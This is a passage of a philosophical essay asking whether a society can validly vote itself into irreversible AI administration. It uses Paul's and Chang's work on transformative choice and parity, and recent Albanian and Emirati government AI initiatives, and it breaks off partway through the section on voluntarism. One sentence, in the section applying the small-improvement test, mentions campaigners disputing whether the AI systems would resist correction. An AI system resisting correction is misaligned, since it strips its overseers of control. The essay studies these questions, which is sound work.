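# Commitment, Opting and Self-Making: Can a Society Decide to Value Life Under AI Administration?

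## The decision to be judged

A transformative choice changes who the chooser is, in particular what he or she values or has reason to do. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can make such a choice rationally, because the choice will alter the values a person would use to judge the options. Most of the literature is about individuals, but societies also make choices that change what their members care about. Proposals to hand parts of government to artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question of whether a society could decide to be governed by AI systems and, in the same act, decide to become a society that values living that way.

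In an invented example, the referendum case, a country of 100 voters holds a referendum on AI administration, an arrangement in which AI systems instead of people settle public questions such as taxes, planning, welfare and the drafting of law. For ten years after a yes vote, people can veto what the systems decide. Then the veto lapses, and the proposal contains no way to restore it.

Campaigners usually argue that a measure will give people more of what they already want. The supporters in this country instead concede that their fellow citizens do not now value a life in which nobody votes on a budget or pleads a planning case before an official who might change her mind, but say the vote will make them a people who do. This could be a forecast that ten years of AI administration will accustom people to it until they like it. It could also mean that by voting yes the people take on a new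 value, and so give themselves a reason they lacked the day before. Evidence about how people adapt to new institutions is relevant to the forecast, but the second claim needs a theory of how willing a thing could create a reason for it.

Judging whether this society has decided validly means judging whether the vote settles the matter, as its supporters suppose it does, so that the people who live under the new arrangement have reason to treat it as settled. Whether officials counted the ballots honestly is a separate question, and so is whether the result will turn out well, since a valid decision can turn out badly.

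### Three degrees of AI administration

The phrase "AI administration" covers arrangements that differ in who sets the aims and in whether people can take the power back.

At the first degree, AI carries out human decisions. Parliament decides who qualifies for a housing benefit and how much they receive, and a system processes the applications and payments. At the second degree, AI makes decisions within aims that people set and can revoke. Parliament asks for less child poverty at a certain cost, the system chooses the benefit rates, and next year's parliament can change the aim or switch the system off. At the third degree, AI also sets the aims, and people cannot recall it. The system decides how much child poverty matters against economic growth, and no election can replace it.

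The referendum case ends in the third degree but does not quite begin there. While the veto lasts, people can block whatever they dislike. This still falls short of the second degree, which requires that people be able to replace an old aim with a new one. The voters have also handed over the drafting of law, where a state writes down most of its aims. Once the veto lapses, nobody can give the systems a different task.

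A voter might welcome AI that pays benefits on time and still oppose AI that nobody can withdraw. A poll about "AI in government" alone would therefore provide little evidence of support for the referendum's proposal. Government announcements call for the same caution.

### How far governments had gone by late 2026

In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI-generated figure he introduced as the world's first virtual minister. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as Shehu reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). When Rama presented the government's programme to parliament, opposition lawmakers banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according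 to Fortune (2025).

Diella's title overstated what the system was known to do. Diella had started as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians use public services, and in February 2026 Shehu found that technically it still was one. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. Meanwhile prosecutors were investigating the state agency that had developed Diella. IntelliNews reported in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders, although Diella's own development was not among those tenders. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee procurement. By November Rama was describing a more modest role. In a speech that Tv Klan covered in *Rama prezanton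 reformën në administratën publike* (2026), he called Diella a "servant" that now does much of the work e-Albania users used to do themselves.

The appointment also reached the Constitutional Court. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked it to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court refused on 8 October 2026, largely on procedural grounds. It found that the provisions laid down no general rule it could review and that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers, according to *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026). Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*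 (2026).

The court's full reasoning, published in November, matters more for the referendum case than the outcome does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises it. The judges classed Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They also set out general principles: no technological system may create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies; responsibility stays with the official who holds the power; and institutions must be able to suspend a system when someone may have manipulated its data. The court did not need these principles to reject the request, so it is uncertain how much they will influence a later case. If they hold, though, Albania would have to amend its constitution before it could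 act on a yes vote like the one in the referendum case.

So Diella reaches the first degree. If the government had let it award contracts under rules that parliament could amend, it would have reached the second.

The United Arab Emirates has set a much larger target. On 25 November 2026 its Cabinet approved a strategy for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The strategy aims to bring them into 50% of government operations, services and procedures, train 80,000 federal employees, and at least halve the time it takes to carry out operations and develop strategies. These figures come from *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), by the state news agency WAM. The government wants to reach the 50% within two years, on a common platform that lets AI manage government processes "with little human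 intervention", in the words of The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

It is harder to establish how much the systems will decide, because the people in charge describe this differently. When Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced the initiative, he said that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Huda Al Hashimi, an official who spoke for the project in August, said "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The part of the project she was launching covers policy, strategy and foresight as well as routine services. The government has also introduced an AI adviser to the Cabinet, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). Mohamed Roushdy,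 chief information officer at Reem Finance, thought the 50% target achievable if it counts services in which AI only assists. He told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas still run into problems of trust, governance and accountability.

On this evidence, most of the Emirati plan belongs to the first degree, because an AI adviser leaves the decision with ministers. Parts of the plan would reach the second degree if AI systems came to decide cases themselves, under targets that the Cabinet sets and can withdraw. None of the published aims would give AI systems the power to set aims, and the Cabinet adopted the strategy without a popular vote.

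Both governments also appeal to what people already want. Rama offered honest tenders, and Sheikh Mohammed said that people would spend less time on government transactions. Someone who doubts these promises can dispute them by asking whether the system will deliver. The supporters in the referendum case ask people to vote for something they do not value, which no real government has yet done.

### Reasons, and choices that change the chooser

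A reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. If AI administration would end bribery in public tenders, that is a reason to adopt it. The fact that nobody could remove the systems if they went wrong is a reason not to. Reasons in this sense differ from motives, since the risk of being stuck with a bad system counts against the proposal even if no voter has thought of it. Philosophers call this a given reason, meaning one that counts regardless of what the chooser wills.

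Reasons settle a choice when, taken together, they favour one option over every other. Anyone who then chooses differently makes a mistake. Sometimes reasons leave a choice open, as when someone offered two identical sweets has a reason to take one but no reason to take the left one over the right. The supporters' case depends greatly on whether the referendum is open in a similar way. If the given reasons settle the matter against AI administration, the voters who say yes make a mistake, and it is hard to see how becoming content afterwards would correct it. If the given reasons settle it in favour, a yes is already right, and the voters do not need to become different people to make it so.

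When outcomes are uncertain, the textbook way to find the best option is to compare expected values. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

A contract with an 80% chance of saving a town 10 million and a 20% chance of costing it 5 million has an expected value of 8 − 1 = 7 million. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected value. This method works well for contracts, but it requires a value for every outcome and assumes that the chooser's scale of values will be the same after the choice as before.

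The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices fail to meet these conditions, and her best-known example is the decision to have a child. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), she argues that someone who does not know what it is like to be a parent cannot make this decision rationally, at least not if she bases it on what she thinks it would be like for her. One difficulty is that she has never had this kind of experience, so she has no value to enter for it. Another is that becoming a parent often changes a person's preferences. Even if she could put a value on the outcome, she would have to choose between the preferences she has now and the ones she would have later, and the formula does not specify which to use.

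A change of preferences can upset the calculation even when everyone is fully informed. Suppose that the voters, as they are now, would give life under AI administration a value of 2 and their present life a value of 6, while the people they would become would give the same two lives 9 and 4. The country should vote no by a margin of 4 on the present values, but yes by a margin of 5 on the later ones. The 9 and the 6 are the values people would place on the life they ended up with, but they can't simply be compared, because they come from different scales and a point on one may not be worth a point on the other. Choosing by that comparison would also mean accepting any change, however bad, that left people pleased enough with it.

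Paul's argument applies only to decisions that people base on what the outcome would be like for them. Much of the debate over AI administration is about other things, such as corruption, cost or the danger of an irreversible mistake, and voters can weigh those without knowing what the new life would feel like. Her argument does bear on the claim on which supporters rest their case, that people will come to value the life itself. In one respect the voters are worse off than her prospective parent, who can ask people who have children, for whatever their testimony is worth to her. The voters have nobody to ask, because no country has lived under the third degree of AI administration.

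The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the problem before Paul did. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* explains her view that weighing pros and cons suits a medium-sized decision, such as planning the week's groceries, but breaks down for a big one, because the decision will change the outlook from which the chooser weighs them. In such cases, she held, people "opt" rather than choose in the usual sense, and she hoped that they could at least opt reasonably.

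The philosopher Ruth Chang describes two options as on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Given reasons then don't settle which to choose, but she holds that a person can create a new, will-based reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, and if a society can do this too, the supporters have the theory they need for their claim about the vote.

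### The order of the tests

Chang holds that a will-based reason can decide a choice only when the given reasons have run out, so we must first establish whether they have run out in the referendum. If they have not, the vote cannot supply the deciding reason. Otherwise, we must ask whether committing produces a new reason, and whether people who mark a ballot have committed to anything. We can then use Ullmann-Margalit's work to check how the change comes about, since a people may knowingly face an irrevocable choice or may slide into a new life without ever having faced it. After that, we can examine the supporters' promise that people can make themselves value the result.

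All of this treats the chooser as one person. But there are 100 voters, so it must be shown that they can decide as a single agent, and then whom their decision binds, since some will have voted no and other people will be born after the veto has lapsed. The last test, which concerns the lapse of the veto, is whether the voters can give away the power to decide that every earlier test assumes they have.

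## Check whether the reasons have run out

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang calls a choice hard when one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Her usual examples are choices between careers, but in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012) she also mentions a government that must choose between two policies.

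The referendum looks like a hard choice. Self-government gives people more control over how they live together, AI administration might leave them healthier and richer, and a voter can struggle to call either better overall. The reasons may seem to have run out, which could mean several things. Chang thinks the options in the cases that interest her are comparable but on a par. She rejects three other explanations for these cases: that people don't know enough to tell which option is better, that there is no common unit in which to measure values such as control and health, and that the options can't be compared at all.

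The supporters need the referendum to be a case of parity, since only then could a commitment supply the deciding reason. If the voters don't know which option is better, one option may well be better, and voting for the other would be a mistake however sincerely they commit to it.

### The small-improvement test

To show that two options are not equally good, Chang improves one of them slightly and asks whether it becomes the better option. Suppose that a diner tries a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and what matters is which tastes better to her right now. The argument runs as follows:

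1. Neither the pie nor the sorbet tastes better to her.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than the pie without it.
3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty. If they were, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet, and step 3 would be false.
5. So the pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

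When two things really are equal, however, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. If someone adds a penny to one of two ten-pound notes, for example, that pile is worth more.

Ignorance can also produce this pattern. Someone who can't tell which of two sealed envelopes contains more money still can't tell after a friend slips a pound into one, even though one probably does contain more. The dessert example avoids this problem because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss, but nobody has that kind of authority on which form of government is better for a country.

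*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) therefore gives an example in which people have to rely on evidence. An appointments committee compares the philosophical talent of two candidates, Aye and Bea. The members study everything both have written, ask for opinions from around the world, argue at length, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. They have evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. A sceptic can still insist that they are wrong, but must then explain why careful people so regularly make this mistake.

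She also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement about a particular pair. A large enough rise in a lawyer's salary would make law a better career than some very different one, and a large enough cut would make it worse. But it seems incredible that a single dollar could turn law from worse to better, so there must be some salary, which nobody has to identify, at which it is neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, a
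difference of only a dollar. So none of the three usual relations holds at that salary.

People can rarely know for certain that a judgement about values is correct. Chang thinks they need only practical certainty before acting on one, which means enough confidence given what is at stake. A commuter needs less evidence to be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights than that she didn't leave her baby in the car. The same holds for the judgement that neither of two options is better, so voters deciding on an arrangement that nobody will be able to undo need much more evidence of parity than a diner does.

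### Comparing without a common unit

Chang agrees that many values share no unit of measurement, which is what philosophers usually mean by calling them incommensurable. She denies that this makes a choice hard. No unit measures the value of both a lifetime's achievement and a slice of pie, but the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life. Voters likewise don't need a common unit for freedom and health to see that a free and prosperous country is better off than an enslaved and starving one.

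Incomparability is a more serious alternative. Many philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the options can't be compared, because neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang replies that this follows only if better, worse and equally good are the only ways two things can compare. Her chaining argument is meant to show that some of these options are comparable.

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative and that they were not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, in which each is just like the one before but slightly less gifted in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that, going back up the series, so small a difference could make Mozart incomparable with a sculptor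 when he was comparable with the last one. If it never does, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, and there must be a fourth way for things to compare.

A similar chain connects the options in the referendum. AI administration so incompetent that hospitals close and pensions go unpaid would be worse than self-government, and therefore comparable with it. Suppose the AI systems then get better at running hospitals and pensions, a little at a time, until they perform as well as their supporters expect. If no single improvement destroys comparability, the two options on the ballot are comparable.

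Chang limits this argument to considerations that people can balance against each other, and some can't be balanced. Suppose that nobody may weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If two people score 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in the other, the states are incomparable. But if the first person's score in the second state rises by one point, that state becomes 10 and 10, which is better than the first, so a small change has made the two states comparable. A voter who thinks that nobody can weigh political freedom against welfare at all could reject the argument for this reason. If she thinks instead that freedom always comes first, the given reasons have not run out for her, because they favour self-government.

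Small changes can also add up to a new consideration. A lawyer whose salary keeps rising eventually joins the very rich, which may matter apart from the money. In the referendum case, cutting the veto from ten years to nine is a small change, but removing the last chance to recall the systems makes the decision irreversible, and that may count as a separate consideration. It is safer to build the chain from changes in competence and keep the terms of the veto fixed.

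Henrik Andersson objects in *Parity and Comparability* that Chang has assumed her conclusion, since any difference, however large, consists of small ones. Chang answers in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that small differences can also separate incomparable things, and that she relies on her principle only in a limited set of cases. Much of her argument therefore depends on whether readers share her intuition about cases such as Mozart and Michelangelo.

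Chang has a separate argument against incomparability, based on the assumption that people can make hard choices rationally. She asks what would make choosing one option rational if nothing could be said about how the options compare overall. Joseph Raz, who believes in incomparability, suggests that a person's wants could. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear makes it rational to take the pear. Chang objects that if the want is relevant, it belonged in the comparison from the start, and counting it afterwards counts it twice. The same objection would apply to supporters who concede that neither option is better and then cite the popularity of AI administration as a tie-breaker. But an existentialist could reject her assumption and say that people make their deepest choices without guidance from reasons.

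Her positive account of parity concerns the difference between two options. If the difference favours one of them, that one is better. If it favours neither and is zero, they are equally good. If it favours neither but is not zero, they are on a par. She thinks this can happen when the options are very different in kind but similar in overall value, as an original but careless essay and a polished but derivative one might be when both deserve a B.

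### A worked example

Suppose that only two things matter, self-direction and welfare, and that voters can score each out of ten. Self-government scores 8 for self-direction and 5 for welfare. AI administration scores 3 and 9. The overall value of an option depends on how much weight, *w*, self-direction should get:

total = *w* × self-direction + (1 − *w*) × welfare

Suppose also that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. The table gives the totals at both ends of this range, first with the original scores and then with a higher and a lower welfare score for AI administration.

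| Welfare score of AI administration | Self-government, *w* = 0.4 | AI administration, *w* = 0.4 | Self-government, *w* = 0.6 | AI administration, *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 9.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

With the original scores, AI administration wins at a weight of 0.4 and self-government wins at 0.6. Raising the welfare score to 9.5 improves AI administration at every weight, but self-government still wins at 0.6. The options therefore behave as the small-improvement test requires.

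Now suppose that the score of 9 left out the risk of disaster, and that including it lowers the score to 6. Self-government then wins at every reasonable weight. The voters had left out a reason that settles the choice, so their reasons had not run out.

The same model shows why parity is not transitive. AI administration with a welfare score of 9.5 is on a par with self-government, and self-government is on a par with AI administration at 9, but AI administration is better at 9.5 than at 9.

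This is a simplified model, not Chang's definition of parity. It is close to the approach in Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), which builds on the idea that value depends on which attitudes are fitting. On his account, one option is better than another when people ought to prefer it, and two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 stands for one permissible way of ordering the options. Chang is sympathetic to this approach but doesn't want to assume that value is a matter of fitting attitudes. She also doubts that values generally have units, and scoring options out of ten assumes that they do.

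Two options aren't necessarily on a par just because their ranges of totals overlap. The ranges for self-government (6.2 to 6.8) and AI administration (5.4 to 6.6) overlap, but the range for AI administration also overlaps with the range for a version with a welfare score of 9.5 (5.6 to 6.9), which is better at every weight. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that no such representation by intervals is compatible with parity.

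Leaving out the weights causes a different problem. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026), a conference talk that represents values as lists of scores, treats two things as on a par when each is better than the other in some respect. By that definition, AI administration would still be on a par with self-government after its welfare score had fallen to 6, because 6 is more than 5. This standard is too easy for the supporters to meet, since nearly any policy is better than its rival in some respect. The voters need to know whether the respects in which AI administration is better could reasonably outweigh those in which it is worse.

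### Are hard cases only vague?

John Broome thinks that hard cases require no fourth relation. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colours near the purple end definitely are not. For some in between there is no definite answer, because "redder than" is vague. He takes the same view of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could stay in occupied France with his mother, who needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. If the journey were easy and he could do a lot for the liberation of France, leaving would definitely be better. If the journey were very dangerous and likely to fail, staying would definitely be better. For cases in the middle, Broome thinks it is vague which is better, whereas Chang would say it is definitely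 false that either is better.

The example's arithmetic fits his view equally well. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson notes that many ordinary words depend on several dimensions with no exact "exchange rate" between them. Baldness depends on the number, thickness and distribution of a man's hairs, but nothing fixes exactly how many extra hairs make up for their being thin. On this reading, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one way to make a vague exchange rate between self-direction and welfare precise. A comparison is definitely true if it holds at every weight in that range. Self-government is therefore definitely better when AI administration scores 6 for welfare, but there is no definite answer when it scores 9.

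Broome's main formal argument is that vagueness explains why hard cases come in degrees. AI administration is better at weights up to about 0.44 with a welfare score of 9, and up to about 0.47 with a score of 9.5. So it seems closer to being the better option at 9.5. A theory of vagueness can explain this, because the claim that AI administration is better holds on more of the precise versions. If the options are on a par at both scores, the claim is false at both. Broome admits that this is inconclusive, since a defender of parity might account for degrees in another way.

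Broome used to rely on a stronger premise, the collapsing principle. Applied to value, it implies that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample that Broome now accepts. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and has no other preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it's vague whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large.

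Elson defends the vagueness view without this principle. He argues that words for values are vague, and that their vagueness already explains why neither option seems better and why a small improvement makes no clear difference. Anyone who wants to add a fourth relation has to show why it is needed. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) also objects that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but taking away enough grains does. Chang accepts that her argument has this form but notes that sound arguments can have it too. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number in the series is natural. She adds that "comparable" doesn't seem vague, because two things are either comparable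 or not. Elson thinks this defence fails.

Chang has two replies of her own to the vagueness view, and both concern what happens when somebody has to choose.

People can settle a vague question by stipulation. If it's vague whether a man is bald, we can agree to count him as bald, and no question remains about whether he is. But if someone comparing a career in banking with one in interior design stipulates that banking is better, the question of how the careers compare is as open as before. Chang calls what remains unsettled "resolutional remainder". Defenders of vagueness have tried to explain it away. J. Robert Williams suggests that people remain uneasy because they know that others, just as well informed, might have stipulated differently, and Cristian Constantinescu points to anxiety about high stakes. Chang answers that the remainder isn't a feeling. A teacher who stipulates that one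 child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's may feel no unease, but she hasn't settled which is more beautiful. Constantinescu also proposes that vagueness about values may differ from other vagueness in this respect. Chang replies that if it does, it isn't vagueness as philosophers have so far understood it.

Chang's other reply concerns series of choices. Suppose someone turns down a job in banking for one in interior design, and then gives up design for the same banking job without the annual bonus. Neither option seemed better in either choice, but the person ends up with a worse job than the one they first turned down. On the vagueness view they must have made a mistake somewhere, because however we sharpen the meaning of "better", design can't be better than banking with the bonus and also worse than banking without it. Chang thinks there need be no mistake, because hard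 choices allow a rational person to change direction even when this leaves them worse off. Broome answers that on the vagueness view the error can be spread over the two choices, so that most of it may lie in the decision to leave banking, but for Chang there still needn't be an error at all.

Neither reply seems decisive. A defender of vagueness can deny that anything is left to settle once we have agreed on a weight, or can regard the banker's return as an understandable mistake. Both sides might also be partly right. Rabinowicz argues against Broome that vagueness is compatible with other kinds of incommensurability, and builds a model that allows both. In the example, it could be vague whether 0.39 is a reasonable weight while 0.45 and 0.55 definitely are.

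On both views, self-government is better if it is ahead at every reasonable weight, whether each weight stands for a permissible preference or for a precise version of a vague word. The views differ when it is ahead at some reasonable weights and behind at others. On Chang's view, the options in the referendum are then on a par, and a commitment may decide between them. On the vagueness view, voters may be free to settle the matter by a judgement call, which Williams thinks people can make "randomly and groundlessly". A yes vote might then be permissible, but its supporters would need another argument to show that it gives people a new reason.

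### The test applied to the referendum

Before voters compare the two options, they have to agree on the respect in which they are comparing them. On Chang's account, one thing can be better than another only in some respect, even if that respect is just a list of everything that matters to the choice. If one voter thinks AI administration is better at processing benefit claims and another thinks it is worse as a way for a people to live together, they haven't yet disagreed. The list also has to be complete. It would include what the country owes to people who vote no, which needs separate treatment.

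On the scores in the example, AI administration wins only if self-direction gets a weight below about 0.44. Voters who think self-direction matters at least as much as welfare will therefore find that the reasons favour self-government, by 6.5 to 6 when the weights are equal. For the options to be on a par, it must be reasonable to give welfare clearly more weight than self-direction. Each voter can ask whether it is, but if voters settle on different weights, the question is whether a society can decide as one agent.

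The result also depends heavily on the risk of disaster. If the welfare score of AI administration falls below about 8.3, self-government is better at every reasonable weight. Suppose that AI administration would score 9 if it worked and 0 if it failed disastrously. Even a roughly 7% chance of disaster would bring the expected score below that line. The supporters' case for parity therefore holds only if the risk is small, and they need good evidence that it is, because nobody could correct the mistake after ten years.

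Parity between the two options on the ballot would also not show that adopting the proposal is reasonable. The country could introduce AI administration and keep the veto permanently. If this raised the score for self-direction from 3 to 5, it would beat the version on the ballot at every reasonable weight, unless keeping the veto lowered welfare by more than about 1.3 points. Supporters might argue that it would, because politicians would keep blocking measures that work. Without that argument, the given reasons favour a permanent veto over a lapsing one, whatever they imply about self-government.

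A voter who mistakes ignorance for parity will usually be unsure about facts. For example, she may not know whether the chance of disaster is 1%, which would put the options in the example on a par, or 20%, which would make self-government better. Her indecision doesn't show that the options are on a par. A small improvement to one of them, such as slightly faster benefit payments, probably won't end it, just as an extra pound doesn't settle the choice for the person with the envelopes.

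One way to tell ignorance from parity is to ask her what she would think if the main forecasts were certain. If she could then say which option was better, she had lacked information. If she still found, after careful thought, that neither was better, she would have the kind of evidence of parity that the committee had about Aye and Bea. Public debate can provide a similar clue. When campaigners mostly argue about how often the systems would fail, or whether they would resist correction, further evidence could settle their disagreement.

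Chang requires people to look into what they can reasonably find out before they act on a judgement of parity, rather than rely on what they already believe. She doesn't require them to know everything an omniscient adviser would know, since then nobody could ever act on such a judgement. In the referendum case, voters could find out a great deal more than they know. No country has lived under the third degree of AI administration, so the welfare score of 9 is a guess. A trial that people could end at any time would give them evidence about competence and everyday life, although it could not fully show what happens once nobody can recall the systems. The supporters haven't shown that the options are on a par. It is more likely that the voters don't know how the options compare, which a vote can't remedy.

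## Commit, and see whether a new reason results

Suppose a trial has answered the main factual questions in the referendum case, but a voter who has thought hard about the results still finds neither option better, so her given reasons don't settle the choice. On most theories of rational choice, she may vote either way, and nothing she does in the polling booth can give her more reason to vote one way than the other.

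In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) traces this conclusion to the assumption, shared by nearly all such theories, that choosing something can never give a person a reason to choose it. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she calls the broader view that people only ever discover their reasons a dogma. A walker who meets a snake, for example, discovers a reason to stand still. According to Chang's own theory, hybrid voluntarism, people can also create some of their reasons by an act of will. If the theory is true, the voter can give herself a reason to vote yes.

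### How committing is supposed to work

A child's wish for a toy gives her mother a reason to buy it, and Chang asks what makes the wish a reason. One answer is that satisfying it would make the child feel safe and happy, which is good whatever the mother wills, so the wish is a given reason. But the mother may also have committed to her daughter's needs and interests, and then her commitment makes the wish a will-based reason too. The two reasons rest on the same fact but differ in their ground, meaning what makes that fact count in favour of buying the toy.

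A reason is given if the person does not control its ground. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, Chang (2021) imagines someone who will receive a million dollars if she wants to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake. She can want to eat it for the money, and she could pay a hypnotist to implant the required desire, but she can't just decide to have it. Chang therefore counts reasons that come from desires as given, along with reasons that come from the goodness of things. A strong public appetite for AI administration would not amount to a commitment, because a commitment is something people do rather than something that happens to them.

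Her fullest example is a woman deciding whether to have a child, simplified so that only the woman's own well-being matters. Parenthood and childlessness are on a par. The woman then puts her will behind some feature of parenthood, such as the bond between parent and child. This makes the bond a will-based reason to have a child, in addition to any given reason it already supplied. Since the given reasons favoured neither option, the new reason may give her most reason to become a parent. A voter could do the same in the referendum by putting her will behind the fact that, under AI administration, nobody could get a favourable ruling by knowing the right minister.

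The woman has also changed. Her reasons for and against having a child used to be on a par, and now she has most reason to have one. Chang calls this a change in her "normative character", roughly the sort of person she is with respect to what she has reason to do. Normative character is less fundamental than a person's deepest principles. Someone who moves to the country may keep all her views about right and wrong and still turn from an overcommitted multitasker into a person who spends her evenings on a porch swing. People can also misjudge whether they have changed. A new father may notice only after months of changing nappies that he no longer puts himself first, and a concertgoer may be wrongly convinced that the music has changed him.

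Chang strictly defines normative character as a person's will-based reasons. Some of her examples fit this definition poorly, since moving to the country also changes many of a person's given reasons. But the definition gives the supporters' promise a precise meaning. A people that values life under AI administration would be one whose members have will-based reasons in favour of it. They might not enjoy it yet, and a citizen who came to enjoy it without ever committing to it would not have changed in the relevant way.

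### Changed by the choice, or by what follows it

In 1999 Mike May had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. He had held downhill skiing records and invented a satellite navigation system for blind people, but after the operation he struggled to pick out a can of Coke in a shop, or to hold a conversation while looking at the other person. Chang calls his choice event-based because an event that followed from it changed him. The event need not be an experience. She suggests that Steve Jobs was transformed by losing his job when Apple fired him, not by what losing it felt like.

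In a choice-based transformation, the act of choosing itself changes the person. Chang's example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone. On Chang's account, she may become a different person before she leaves, because the decision has given her reasons she didn't have before.

Events often change people's reasons without requiring any special act of will. Someone who punches a stranger on the nose acquires a reason to make amends, and someone who has a child acquires a reason to look after it. Chang says that these events trigger a reason because a principle connecting the event with the reason was already true, such as the principle that if you have a child, you have a reason to care for it. This principle applies in much the same way to a parent who had the child by accident, so choice plays no essential part. But when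 a reason is grounded in a commitment, the commitment itself makes the consideration a reason, without any such principle.

The supporters predict that ten years of AI administration will accustom people to it. That would be an event-based change, and it could happen even if a foreign power had imposed the system. The supporters also claim that people take on a new value by voting for it. Only this second claim describes a choice-based change and depends on hybrid voluntarism.

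Chang thinks ordinary theories of choice can deal with event-based changes. She argues, against Paul, that people can put rough values on experiences they have never had. Before his operation, May might have estimated a 50% chance that seeing would thrill him, a 35% chance that it would confuse and depress him, and a 10% chance that it would scare him. He already knew what it was like to be thrilled, depressed or scared. He could also have counted benefits other than how sight feels, such as relying less on other people for everyday tasks. Voters can make similar estimates, because they already know what it is like to have an efficient service or to have nobody to complain to. Their ignorance of the new life makes the forecast uncertain, but they can still weigh it.

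### Committing, plumping and drifting

A person can select an option without committing to it. Chang calls this choosing in a thin sense, whereas someone who commits chooses in a thick sense. People who choose only thinly between options on a par either plump or drift. To plump is to select for no reason. This differs from picking one of two identical sweets, where their being equally good is a reason to take either. In Chang's earlier work, however, people "pick" between options on a par and "plump" only when their reasons can't justify any choice.

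People drift when they let circumstances settle the matter. Someone may become a parent because all her friends are doing it, or because she is terrified of regretting a childless life on her deathbed. She may also remain childless because she never seriously considers the question. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, quotes Chang's remark that "law schools are populated with drifters". Drifters and plumpers may end up thoroughly changed, but on Chang's view they do not bring about the change themselves.

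Three people cast identical votes for AI administration in the referendum. One has put her will behind a public life without favours, another followed her party's advice, and a third tossed a coin. If Chang is right, only the first has a new reason to support AI administration, but the vote count can't distinguish her from the other two.

Asking people whether they have committed would not fully solve this, because Chang holds that commitment need not be conscious. She describes a man who thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would give his life for the partner he has lived with for decades. He has committed to her but would deny it. A voter may also sincerely announce a commitment she hasn't made.

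### Could people will any reason they liked?

The usual objection to voluntarism is that if willing something gives a person a reason to do it, she can apparently justify any act by willing it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, argues that reasons have their source in the will. In reply, Gerald Cohen described a Mafioso who wills that he shoot his enemy in the kneecaps. Cohen argued that if Korsgaard were right, willing this would give the Mafioso a reason to do it, and it plainly doesn't. Chang notes in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* that Hobbes's critics had raised much the same difficulty long before.

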